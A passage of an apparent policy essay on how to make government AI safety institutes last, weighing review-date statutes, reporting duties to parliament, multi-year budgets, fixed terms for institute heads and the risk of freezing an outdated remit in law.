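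The scores may be biased by hindsight, since whoever assigns them already knows how each institute has fared. They may, for example, rate the British team's skills more highly because its institute has done well. The causes also influence one another. A prime minister who values an institute gives it money and moves it closer to the prime minister's office, so it is hard to tell whether the money, the move or the prime minister's support protected it.

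### Designing a role to last

A statute with a review date would give an institute a firmer basis while its best form is still uncertain. The law could require parliament to examine the institute's work after four or five years, but let the institute continue if parliament doesn't act. Automatic expiry is risky. Of the three studies of expiry clauses in the review by Kuipers and colleagues, two found that the clauses shortened a body's life. To avoid what happened to the pandemic office, the law should also require the government to fill the top job within a set time and specify a minimum number of staff. The drawbacks are that a bill takes parliamentary time and gives opponents a chance to weaken the institute or attach it to an unrelated dispute.

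A duty to report to parliament would make any loss of mandate visible. The head could publish a yearly account of which models the institute had tested, whether it had access before release, how many testers it employed and what advice ministers had rejected. With such a duty, the American centre could not have stopped publishing without breaking the law. Some results have to stay secret because they would help an attacker or reveal how a company's model works. The head could present these to a few members of parliament in a closed session, though developers might still share less if they feared leaks.

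A multi-year budget lets an institute offer longer contracts and buy computing power in advance. It also makes a sudden cut easier to notice. But a fixed sum can fall short if testing gets more expensive, and it ties up money that might do more good elsewhere. In many countries a new parliament can change the budget anyway. A guaranteed minimum with yearly additions would be more flexible than a fixed total.

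A fixed term of around five years would protect the head from dismissal for an unwelcome finding, particularly if the term did not end in an election year. The rapid turnover of directors at the American centre shows how much continuity a small body can lose. But specialists may refuse to commit to five years at government pay. A government may also be stuck with someone who turns out to be bad at the job, so the law could let ministers remove a head for serious failures if they gave parliament their reasons.

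A government that can adopt only one of these measures should probably start with the duty to report. It costs little, and parliament would learn when an institute was losing its money, staff or access. A determined government could weaken the institute anyway, but ministers would have to explain themselves while it could still be saved.

### Could a law freeze the wrong remit?

A durable body may keep doing work that no longer matters. Kuipers and colleagues mention a steamboat inspection service as the kind of organisation that becomes obsolete, and AI changes much faster than steamboats did. A law written in 2023 might have listed the dangers of chatbots but omitted agents that break into other organisations' computers. Elected governments also have a legitimate interest in changing priorities, and an institute they cannot redirect could waste scarce experts' time for years.

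This is a better reason to keep a detailed list of risks out of law than to leave the whole institute unprotected. James and colleagues found that replacement agencies did no better than the old ones, which suggests that governments often gain little by starting again. The Institute for Government concluded that British ministers had scrapped bodies such as Public Health England without properly understanding what those bodies did.

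Lewis thought that if agencies end so easily, detailed legal duties, administrative procedures or budget rules might protect a policy better than an agency's structure does. For AI, the law could fix the duty to test the most advanced models, the reporting requirement and the independence of the institute's head, while letting ministers change the list of risks. A hostile minister could then remove an inconvenient subject, such as the loss of human control. To limit this, the law could require ministers to publish any change, with the institute's opinion of it, some weeks before it takes effect.
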